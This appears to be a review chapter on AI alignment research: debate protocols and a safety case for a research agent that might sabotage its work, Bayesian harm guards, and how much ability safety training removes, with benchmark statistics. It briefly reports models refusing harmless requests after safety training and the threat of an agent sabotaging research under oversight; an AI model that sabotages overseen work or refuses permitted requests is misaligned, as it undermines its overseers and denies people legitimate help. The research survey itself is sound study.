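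The protocol also needs an argument that a human could have checked in full, given enough time. Shorter debates, in which the two sides examine only one branch of the argument, are vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Suppose a debater claims that a large number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding a factor could take longer than anyone has. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and asserts that each range contains none. Both sides know that at least one of these assertions is false, but neither can tell which.

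*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by changing the second debater's job. The prover breaks a claim into $q$ smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability. The prover earns reward only by showing that a probability is too high or too low. If neither side can locate the false claim, the estimator can give every claim a small chance of being false, and the prover earns almost no reward.

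The cost is on the order of

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^3}{\eta^2}$$

calls to the prover's model, where $n$ is the length of the question, $d$ the number of levels in the argument and $\eta$ the tolerated error in the debaters' scores. The tolerance must shrink as the argument gets deeper. Suppose every claim rests on three others, all true, and stands as long as any two of them hold. With ten levels, the full argument has about 59,000 basic claims. If we set the constants to 1 and ask for correct answers 95% of the time on a question 1,000 bits long, the bound allows about $10^{17}$ calls. In this example it falls below the size of the full argument only when that argument has around $10^{65}$ claims. The bound therefore gives a developer no reason to expect a saving on an argument of ordinary size.

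The honest prover also needs a stable argument, meaning one that still holds when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If the only efficient arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, and more computation doesn't remove this limitation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept it for the sake of safety, since the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one. Their first definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

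Two other results from 2026 reduce the demands on the judge. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work hadn't analysed how much human oversight debate would need in practice. They prove that a judge can settle a computation of $s$ elementary operations by reading at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate, or about 33 bits for a billion operations. However, they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't limit how much computation the debaters need.

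Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. Their alternative, in *How to Avoid Debate*, needs only one system. It works if the final answer would stay the same despite errors in a small fraction of the human judgements behind it, because the judge can then spot-check. If the answer can tolerate errors in 1% of judgements, one version needs on the order of 100 checks, assuming a cheating system has limited computing power. No such method can work for every computation, since some answers depend on every judgement being right.

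### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The central step, which they call an asymptotic guarantee, is an argument that high performance in training implies approximate alignment.

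The case has four parts. Training must bring the agent close to the best possible play in the debate game, and best play must mean that it rarely gives wrong answers. Continued training must keep the error rate low once the company uses the agent, and the agent must work in a setting where a few errors can't do serious harm. Debate theory mainly supports the second part. It compares the agent's answers with those of an ideal review that follows every branch of every argument, which nobody could carry out, and not with those of an agent that had no debate training.

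For the first part, Buhl and colleagues allow the estimator at most a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. For a task of $N$ steps, this rules out a factor such as $2^N$ but permits $N^2$, which is a million when the task has a thousand steps.

The plan also adds work after training, because debates cover every answer the agent gives. The company uses a finished research paper only if it passes every one of several debates. If a sound paper has an independent 95% chance of passing each debate, ten debates would reject about 40% of sound papers.

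### Caution about unknown harms

Bayesian guarantees apply to a guard that checks each action before an agent carries it out. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues study a guard for cases where the true hypothesis about the world is unknown. The guard gives every hypothesis a starting weight, updates the weights as data arrive, and searches for hypotheses that are still plausible and predict harm.

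If the observations come independently from one fixed source, and the true hypothesis is among those the guard considers, the weight of the truth approaches 1. The guard's estimate of harm then approaches the real probability. An agent's actions usually affect what it observes next, so this convergence can fail, but a weaker guarantee survives. If the truth starts with weight $w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its weight never falls below $\delta w$. The truth therefore always has some influence on the guard's average prediction, which gives

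$$\text{true probability of harm} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average predicted probability of harm}}{\delta w}.$$

This bound holds from the first observation, but relying on it means blocking many actions. With $w = 1/1{,}000$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the guard can certify that a risk is below 1% only if its average prediction is below one in ten million. Few useful actions would pass this test at the start. More data can lower the average by ruling out hypotheses that predict high risk, but the inequality does not limit how long that will take.

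In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose building the guard from a Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. It generates theories to explain the data and answers questions by weighing those theories. A neural network can only approximate the correct weight for each theory, so here computation has to grow as well as data. Even with the correct weights, the guard might block a harmless action because the evidence doesn't yet rule out harm.

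### Theory first, costs later

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong case from their guarantee, but they value their sketch of the argument because it shows which evidence is missing. They would combine the theory with tests of the agent's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. On this view, asymptotic theory helps designers choose what to build, and measuring the cost comes afterwards.

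Two examples give this reply some support. DPO came from rearranging the formula for an idealized optimum, and it removed a stage of training. The analysis of obfuscated arguments led to a different way to divide the work between debaters, which engineers can try whether or not the bound is useful to them.

Leaving the rest until later is also risky, because a developer who learns the cost only at the end has already committed to the design. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for justifying a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use them to consider hazards throughout a system's life.

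Few experiments have measured debate so far, and their results are mixed. In those that Buhl and colleagues review, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this improvement hasn't appeared when the debaters had little or no extra information. They also warn that training may converge slowly because of "bad constants or exponents". A model may have learned something from long exposure to examples, much as an experienced researcher does, and turning that knowledge into an explicit argument could take a very large tree of claims.

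## What does an equal benchmark score show?

An equal benchmark score shows that any loss of ability was too small for that test to detect. On a typical test, the loss could still be several percentage points, or it could be limited to one skill that has little weight in the average. Between 2021 and 2023, when developers were first turning language models into assistants, they began to use equal scores as evidence.

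### The first measurements

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried one of the simplest safety measures. They put a long prompt before each question, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models of various sizes on programming, with and without the prompt. The smaller models wrote worse code with it, presumably because it confused them, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by nearly the same amount at every model size. Changing the format of the questions affected the scores far more than the prompt did.

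Askell and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax is small for large models, but warned that stronger measures might have a larger one. Their tests didn't account for the space that the 4,600-word prompt took up, which was more than half of the 8,192 tokens that the models could process at once. Training a model to behave as if the prompt were there frees that space, but people who compared the two versions preferred the one with the real prompt about 53% of the time.

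In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested a stronger method, the feedback training behind InstructGPT. Scores fell on SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (common sense) and French-to-English translation. Mixing in the original training text, the partial repair that Leike described, raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's but left the other three below. Penalizing the model more heavily for drifting from its starting point lost much of the improvement in its answers and still didn't fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores.

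They also compared how much computation training took. Training the largest InstructGPT on human-written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took another 60. (One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day.) Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so alignment added about 1.8%. As *Large Language Models* (2026) points out, figures like these leave out the cost of human labels, which for InstructGPT came from a team of about 40 contractors. Leike's guess for the whole cost was much higher, at 5–20%, perhaps because of labels, staff time and experimental runs.

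The tests covered little of what customers used the product for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) added training against harmful answers, which they say InstructGPT lacked. They averaged scores on seven standard tests at each model size. Alignment training caused "severe" losses in small models. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters beat same-sized models without alignment training when given no worked examples, and did about as well when given some. The large models got worse only on TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge. The researchers' answer to whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models was "an almost-categorical no".

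This is the main early evidence that the tax shrinks with scale. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less of what they know when they learn something new. Their results also suggest that the training may have taught the large models to recognize a question more than it improved their answers. A raw model often fails to identify the task in a bare question, but worked examples make the task clear, and the advantage disappeared once both models had them. Size doesn't guarantee a zero tax either, since InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on three tests, though its largest version had 175 billion parameters.

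The best-known claim of equal scores comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which found that GPT-4 did "equally well on average" on multiple-choice exam questions before and after feedback training. Before the training, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy. When it gave an answer a 70% probability, for example, it was right roughly 70% of the time. Feedback training considerably weakened this match on a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. So a model can score the same as before even though its confidence has become a less reliable sign of when it might be wrong.

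OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could not work out what the equal score had cost. As part of the safety work, more than 50 outside experts attacked the model.

### Post-training since 2023

Post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text, was a small finishing step when OpenAI built InstructGPT. Since then, developers have also used it to teach models to reason by rewarding correct answers. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) estimates that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters would take 70,000 hours or more on A100 chips. Even if the chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, that would be about 90 petaflop/s-days. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT, a model more than a hundred times the size, took 60 petaflop/s-days. Some recipes need less compute,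 including one that took 3,800 hours.

InstructGPT's 1.8% figure is a poor guide to how much compute safety training takes today. The share could be higher now because post-training has grown, but much of that growth has gone toward reasoning rather than safety.

The growth also means that the comparison OpenAI made with GPT-4 no longer isolates the effect of safety training. Suppose reasoning training adds 15 points to a mathematics score and safety training takes away 5. A table comparing the pretrained and finished models would show only a 10-point gain.

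### No significant difference

Suppose a developer gives a safe model 500 questions and its comparison model another 500 of the same kind, and both get 80% right. Each score is only an estimate of how the model would do on an endless supply of such questions. The 95% interval for the difference between them is

$$0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx \pm 0.05,$$

or 5 points either way. Two identical scores are what we might see if the safe model were equally good, but also if it were 4 points worse.

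Researchers often report such a result as "no significant difference". The usual significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two models were equally good, and with this few questions, only a large difference in scores would be surprising. If the safe model were actually 2 points worse, the test would detect a difference only about 12% of the time. A developer who wants to report no significant loss therefore has a better chance of doing so with fewer questions.

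Only 16% of the 445 articles about benchmarks in one review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026).

### Agreeing on a loss small enough to ignore

Medical researchers have the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as the standard one. They agree in advance on a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of effectiveness they will treat as unimportant. The test then assumes that the loss is at least that large unless the data make this implausible. A small sample no longer helps the developer, because it provides too little evidence to reject the assumption.

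For two models that answer separate sets of questions, the number needed per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of both models and $\delta$ is the margin. The 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a model whose loss equals the margin. The 0.842 gives a model with no loss at all an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call 80% power. At 80% accuracy and a margin of 1 point, $n$ is about 19,800. If the safe model is really half a point worse, it takes about four times as many questions to show that the loss is below 1 point.

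Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because neither model can get a harder set by chance. A question then affects the difference in scores only if one model gets it right and the other gets it wrong. If that happens on a share $d$ of the questions, and each model is right on half of those, $d$ replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the formula.

If two models each score 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree on 32% of questions, and testing them on the same questions wouldn't make the comparison more precise. But a safe model usually makes many of the same mistakes as the model it came from. If the two disagree on 10% of questions, the interval for the difference in their scores on 500 questions narrows from ±5 points to about ±2.8. Showing that the safe model loses less than 1 point takes about 6,200 questions.

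| Margin | Separate questions, per model | Shared, models disagree on 10% | Shared, models disagree on 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,900 | 1,500 | 620 |
| 1 point | 19,800 | 6,200 | 2,500 |
| 0.5 points | 79,000 | 25,000 | 9,900 |

A model can pass such a test even if its score has dropped. With a margin of 1 point and enough questions, it could pass despite a statistically significant loss of half a point. Small losses can also add up. If a developer adopts five safety measures in turn and each lowers the score by 0.9 points from the previous version, all five could pass while the model loses 4.5 points overall. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the total loss.

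The formula accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, and how a researcher presents them can matter more. In one experiment that Ulurmak and Kurban review, changing the prompt's format moved GPT-3.5's score by a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks. If the chosen format suits the safe model but not its comparison model, adding thousands of questions will narrow the margin of error without removing that bias.

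### What an average can hide

Zhu and colleagues built an add-on for language models that lets a user turn alignment up or down. They trained it on preference data that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When the model chooses its next token, it combines two sets of scores,

$$\lambda h_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)h_{\text{original}},$$

where $h_{\text{original}}$ comes from the model without the add-on and $h_{\text{aligned}}$ from the model with it. At $\lambda = 0$ the add-on has no effect, at 1 it works at its ordinary strength, and at 2 it exaggerates whatever the training changed. The comparison model is a version that already follows instructions, so the results don't credit alignment with teaching it to do so.

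They tested the model Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, CMMLU (a similar test in Chinese), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The last column is the unweighted average of the four scores.

| Strength $\lambda$ | MMLU | CMMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.39 | 81.84 | 82.22 | 56.37 | 72.96 |
| 0.5 | 70.80 | 81.53 | 77.75 | 57.26 | 71.84 |
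| 1 | 70.37 | 81.28 | 72.71 | 58.44 | 70.70 |
| 1.5 | 70.03 | 80.94 | 68.99 | 59.59 | 69.89 |
| 2 | 69.31 | 80.49 | 65.50 | 61.05 | 69.09 |

At double strength, the model's MMLU score falls by 2 points and its average score by 4, but its GSM8K score falls by almost 17. It gets 35% of the GSM8K mathematics problems wrong, up from 18%. Even at ordinary strength, its GSM8K score falls by 9.5 points. Zhu and colleagues describe the decrease in reasoning ability as slight, which is fair for MMLU and CMMLU but not for GSM8K. Some of the GSM8K drop may come from correct answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't parse, but a customer who uses software to parse the answers would have the same problem.

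The same method gave a different result on another model, Llama3.1-8B. Its GSM8K score rose from 57.0 to 60.7 at ordinary strength and fell to 54.7 at double strength, while its MMLU score barely changed. Equal scores on one model are therefore weak evidence about another, even when the developer uses the same training data.

In the conversation test, MT-Bench, the model answers a question and then a follow-up, and another language model marks each reply out of 10. With $\lambda$ at 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 7.21, against 7.22 without the add-on. The averages were nearly equal because the score for the first reply rose from 7.43 to 8.48 while the score for the second fell from 7.01 to 5.94. In one conversation, the model solved a puzzle about five parked cars. When asked in the follow-up for the car colours from last to first, it ignored the puzzle and ranked car colours by general popularity.

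The loss probably occurs because the add-on's training data contained only single exchanges. When the researchers trained the underlying model further on longer conversations, the second reply scored the same with the add-on at 1.5 as without it. A developer who looked only at the average would have had no reason to try the extra training.

### Small losses over many steps

A loss that hardly matters on one question can matter a great deal to an agent that must get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $n$ succeed with probability $p^n$. Suppose the comparison model succeeds on 99.5% of steps and the safe model on 99.0%. On a 500-question test they would differ by two or three questions. Over a longer task the gap grows:

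| Steps | Comparison model finishes | Safe model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 100 | 61% | 37% |

Real agents can notice and correct mistakes. If both models repair half of their errors, they finish 78% and 61% of the 100-step tasks, which is a smaller gap but still a large one. Errors may also cluster in a few difficult tasks, leaving the others nearly unaffected. But safety training might affect the habits an agent needs to recover from mistakes, such as checking its work, and a test of single questions doesn't measure those habits. The surest way to find out is to run both models on long tasks.

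### Tests with no room for a loss

If nearly all of a benchmark's questions are easy for both models, their scores will be close even if one model has become worse at hard questions. Suppose both models always answer 90% of the questions correctly, and safety training has cut accuracy on the other 10% from 60% to 50%. The overall score falls only from 96% to 95%, so a 10-point loss on difficult questions appears as a 1-point loss. A test that is far too hard can also hide differences, because two models that can't answer any of the questions get the same score.

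A test is saturated when the best models' scores are so close that they hardly distinguish the models. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a 2026 study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. A saturated test may still detect a large loss, but a difference of a point or less between two strong models is hard to interpret.

Leaked questions can also hide a decline in ability. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in the pretraining data, both models may have memorized some of them. A safe model that has become worse at working out answers could then keep its score by remembering them. Ulurmak and Kurban describe a comparison between GSM8K and a newly written set of problems of the same style and difficulty. Some models did about as well on both, while others did clearly worse on the new problems. New questions are better for a parity test, even if they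 make the results harder to compare with older papers.

### Parity with which model?

The early studies measured different effects because they used different comparison models. Askell and colleagues compared a model with itself, with and without a prompt. This isolates the effect of the prompt, except that the prompted version also presented each question as part of a conversation. The headline results for InstructGPT, Anthropic's assistant and GPT-4 came from comparisons with a pretrained model, so they also include the benefit of learning to follow instructions.

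Using a helpful-only model as the baseline removes that benefit from the comparison. Developers train it with the same kind of feedback as the finished assistant but leave out the feedback about harm. Bai and colleagues trained such models, and a later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), used them as its starting point. If the finished assistant scores the same as a helpful-only model, that is much better evidence that harmlessness training reduces performance very little than if it scores the same as a pretrained model.

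Outsiders rarely have a helpful-only model, so they may have to edit the refusals out of a released model. A clumsy edit makes the tax look smaller, so a large measured tax is fairly convincing but a small one is less so.

Equal scores matter only if the safe model is also safer than the model it is compared with, because a safety measure that does nothing would leave scores equal too. OpenAI's GPT-4 Technical Report states that GPT-4 is 82% less likely than the older GPT-3.5 to answer disallowed requests, but the equal exam scores come from comparing GPT-4 with its own pretrained version. The two results therefore don't measure the safety gain and any capability loss from the same change.

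The benefit is itself hard to measure. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) further trained four instruction-tuned models on ordinary tasks and compared them with the unmodified versions. Some models trained on multiple-choice questions began to answer dangerous requests with a single letter, and an automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Among models that still wrote sensible replies, a judge for harmful content and a judge for refusals sometimes gave different results about the effect of the training. A parity test needs to check that the safe model's replies make sense before counting them as safe or unsafe.

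### A convincing parity test

A developer who wants to show that a safety measure costs little ability could do the following:

- Train two models from the same starting point with the same data and computation, except that one gets the safety training and the other gets an equal amount of neutral training. Repeat this a few times, since two training runs can differ by luck.
- Show that the first model is safer than the second, using more than one set of requests and more than one judge.
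- Choose the abilities that matter to users and set a margin for each before seeing any results. An average over all of them can be reported as well, but it shouldn't decide the outcome.
- Give both models the same new questions, in several formats, at a difficulty where neither is close to 0% or 100%.
- Include follow-up questions, long tasks and a check of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Count refusals of legitimate requests separately.
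- Publish every result with its interval, along with the staff time, data and computation that the safety measure took.

Setting a separate margin for each ability makes the test much harder to pass. Suppose there are ten abilities, each with a margin of 1 point, and the models disagree on 10% of questions. With 6,200 questions per ability, a safe model that has lost nothing has an 80% chance of passing each test but only about an 11% chance of passing all ten, if chance errors are independent across tests. Raising the chance of passing all ten to 80% takes about 13,400 questions per ability, or 134,000 in total. Running them costs little compared with training a model, but writing that many good new questions is expensive. With a margin of 2 points, about 3,300 questions per ability would be enough, but the developer would have to accept that a loss of up to 2 points in any of the ten abilities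 could go unnoticed.

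## How much ability does safety training remove?

In tests on open models, safety training has lowered accuracy by anywhere from zero to nearly 40 percentage points, and a few models have improved. The largest losses were in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its makers had trained an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct, on worked examples of reasoning, which made it much more accurate but also far more willing to answer harmful questions. Huang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse such questions, with five passes through 1,000 examples. They tried two datasets, DirectRefusal, which has the same short thought before every refusal, and SafeChain, which has a long chain of reasoning first.

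They tested each version on AIME24 (30 competition mathematics problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH500 (500 mathematics problems). The last column is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
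| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight H200 chips and left the model worse at these tests than it had been before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7 points, but it removed just half of the harmful answers. On another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points and did not reduce the share of harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

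The size of the DirectRefusal loss is uncertain. Huang and colleagues found an average loss of 31 points on three tests. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, found an average loss of 17 points on the same tests after training the same model on the same dataset, apparently with the same settings. Differences in scoring may explain some of the gap. Huang and colleagues also didn't train a second copy of the model on 1,000 harmless examples in the same format, so their result doesn't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of any brief, intensive retraining.

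### Why reasoning suffers

One suspected cause of lost ability is that the same weights serve many skills, so a change that makes refusals more likely can also damage the model's algebra. Another is that other models or people usually write the safety examples, and imitating this unfamiliar text may pull the model away from its own way of reasoning. Examples with very short reasoning might also teach it to stop reasoning early on every question.

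DirectRefusal's examples are short and unfamiliar, so its result fits all of these explanations. SafeChain offers weak evidence for the unfamiliar-text explanation. A DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's examples, and training on them lowered a related DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point, compared with 7 for s1.1-32B and 8 for LIMO-32B. But the DeepSeek model's share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the training may have changed that model less.

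### Letting the model rewrite its lessons

Xie and colleagues tested the unfamiliar-text explanation directly. Before training, they had the target model restate each safety example in its own words. If a restatement ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task, they used the original example instead.

The smaller s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. Its average fell to 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, but only to 48.7% after training on the rewritten ones, so rewriting removed about three quarters of the loss. With 600 examples, accuracy on a mathematics test rose with the share that were rewritten, from 29.0% with none to 66.4% with all. In a separate experiment, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of original examples grew from 100 to 600. The scores for 600 original examples differ between the two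 experiments, 29.0% and 16.4%, although the training was apparently the same, so a single run here could be off by ten points or more.

Unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. With STAR-1, another safety dataset, rewriting raised the average only from 40.7% to 44.1%. A reasoning model probably uses more than one line to restate a one-line thought, so rewriting may also have lengthened the DirectRefusal examples. Still, short reasoning looks like the weakest of the suspected causes. The examples in a third dataset, R1-ACT, include an analysis of the request and its harm before the answer, yet training on them cut accuracy to 21.1%, almost as low as training on DirectRefusal did. Xie and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability.

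The paper's most favourable result came from combining the rewritten examples with QLoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The average safety score rose from 38.3% to 98.7%, and average accuracy went from 57.8% to 59.2%, so this model showed no average loss of accuracy on these tests.

Safety training may also require far fewer than a thousand examples. Training on ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the safety score to 89.3%, compared with 99.5% for the full set, although the resulting model also refused many harmless requests. If ability keeps falling as examples are added, much of the loss may come from raising the safety score by the last ten points.

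### Steering around existing skills

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* tests the overwriting explanation. Each training step moves the model's weights along a gradient, the direction that reduces its current error fastest. Its method also computes gradients on small sets of ordinary examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and subtracts the part of each safety step that lies along those directions. For example, if a model has two weights, the safety step is $(3, 4)$ and the direction that affects an existing skill is $(1, 0)$, then the corrected step is $(0, 4)$. The corrected step leaves the skill unchanged, at least for small steps, and is 80% as long as the original.

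Ordinary safety training in two stages lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 64.3 to 51.9. With the correction, the score finished at 64.0, which is good evidence that overwriting caused this loss. But the MMLU score fell more with the correction, from 73.5 to 70.6, than with ordinary training, which lowered it to 72.1.

The protection covers only the abilities a developer selects, so the developer must know in advance which ones to protect. In a one-stage version, safety training cut the score on a test of short factual questions from 3.3 to 1.6. Protecting only truthfulness brought that score back to 3.2 but lowered the IFEval score from 63.2 to 61.7. The extra gradients also lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

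*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses several causes at once. After a warm-up on 100 examples, the model learns by reinforcement from its own answers, so it has little unfamiliar text to imitate. Another model grades its reasoning and answers for safety and usefulness. The training also includes mathematics and coding problems, and it corrects a safety step only when that step would harm reasoning. By contrast, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* subtracts the shared part even when it would have improved an existing skill.

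The table gives the tax in points lost compared with the same model before safety training, so a negative number is a gain. For SAVeR², "before" refers to the model trained by reinforcement learning with a single reward for safety.

| Repair | Model | Tests | Tax before repair | Tax after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten examples | s1.1-7B | Average of GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro | 39.3 | 9.1 |
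| Rewritten examples | s1.1-32B | Average of GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K, AIME24 | 21.4 | 8.3 |
| Corrected gradients | Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| Corrected gradients | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Corrected gradients | Llama3.1-8B | IFEval | 24.0 | 9.6 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Average of five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge | 1.7 | −1.5 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Same five | 3.8 | 0.7 |
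| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Same five | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1 671B | MMLU | – | 1.3 |

The SAVeR² models lost little ability on average even without the gradient correction, so the correction only partly explains why their scores held up. Without it, the 7B model scored 90.6 on MATH-500 and 32.5 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With it, the scores were 93.1 and 33.7. The model had scored 39.8 on LiveCodeBench before any safety training, so even with the correction it lost about 6 points in programming, which the average doesn't show.

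The comparison also makes the method look slightly better than it should, because the safety-trained models had extra practice in mathematics and code and the originals did not. A model with the same practice but no safety training might have scored higher than either version in the table. Sun and colleagues use a fairer baseline, defining the tax of a single training step by comparing it with a step that trains reasoning alone.

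*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and finds that even the repaired methods leave a slight one. The QLoRA and SAVeR² results make "inevitably" hard to defend. More sensibly, Ulurmak and Kurban argue that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume that one must reduce the other.

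### The tax as an angle

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turns this geometry into a general theory. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one straight direction $v$ in that space and each ability to another direction $c$. Training shifts the point by $\delta$, whose length can't exceed a budget $B$. The gain in safety is how far the shift goes along $v$, and the change in ability is how far it goes along $c$:

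$$\Delta_S = \langle v, \delta\rangle, \qquad \Delta_C = \langle c, \delta\rangle.$$

The tax rate is the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies among the ability directions:

$$\tau = \|P_C v\|^2.$$

For a single ability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, this is $\cos^2\alpha$. Young proves that the largest safety gain available for a given change in ability is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}.$$

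The table works this out for $B = 1$. The largest possible safety gain is then 1, whatever the angle.

| Angle | Tax rate $\tau$ | Safety gain with ability unchanged | Change in ability at the largest safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.87 | −0.50 |
| 150° | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.87 |

At an angle of 120°, giving up 13% of the safety gain avoids the entire loss of ability. If real angles are similar, gradient corrections can preserve ability while keeping most of the safety gain.

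The first and third rows have the same tax rate, although ability rises in one and falls in the other, because squaring removes the sign. Young describes a rate of 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of ability, but by the formula that is true only at 180°. The rate is also 1 at 0°, where safety and ability rise together. The rate measures how strongly safety and ability interact, so a developer also needs the sign to know whether to expect a loss.

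Part of the overlap between safety and other abilities shrinks as models grow. A model fits many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, so some of their directions overlap by accident. If $m'$ abilities have only this accidental overlap with safety, and their directions are random, they add about $m'/d$ to the tax rate in a model with $d$ dimensions. For 100 abilities, that is 2.4% at 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% at 16,384. But if the number of abilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, the accidental part doesn't shrink.

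The rest is permanent because it comes from the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation, such as modelling what the reader believes, and making the model larger would not separate the two.

The theory assumes that models represent safety and ability as straight directions. Young cites evidence for this in simple cases such as refusal, but finer distinctions, such as whether a chemistry question is for homework or for a weapon, may need more than one direction. The results also hold only for small changes to the model and for average inputs, not for deliberate attacks. Young says several earlier experiments fit the theory, but doesn't count them as evidence because many other theories would fit them too.

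Young proposes measuring the tax on each task across models of different sizes to see which losses shrink. Xie and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this with two sizes. On the three tests given to both s1.1 models, the loss from ordinary safety training was 46.6 points at 7 billion parameters and 26.3 at 32 billion. After rewriting, the losses were 9.2 and 8.8. We would expect this pattern if one part of the tax shrank with size and another didn't. On GPQA alone, however, the loss after rewriting was larger for the bigger model, at 13.1 points compared with 2.0. The smaller model had scored only 39.9% on this test, where guessing yields 25%, so its score had much less room to fall.

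### Safety work on the training data

Developers can also train for safety during pretraining, before a model learns to be an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. About 1% of the training text was synthetic stories, articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On a second set of questions, which had no matching synthetic documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

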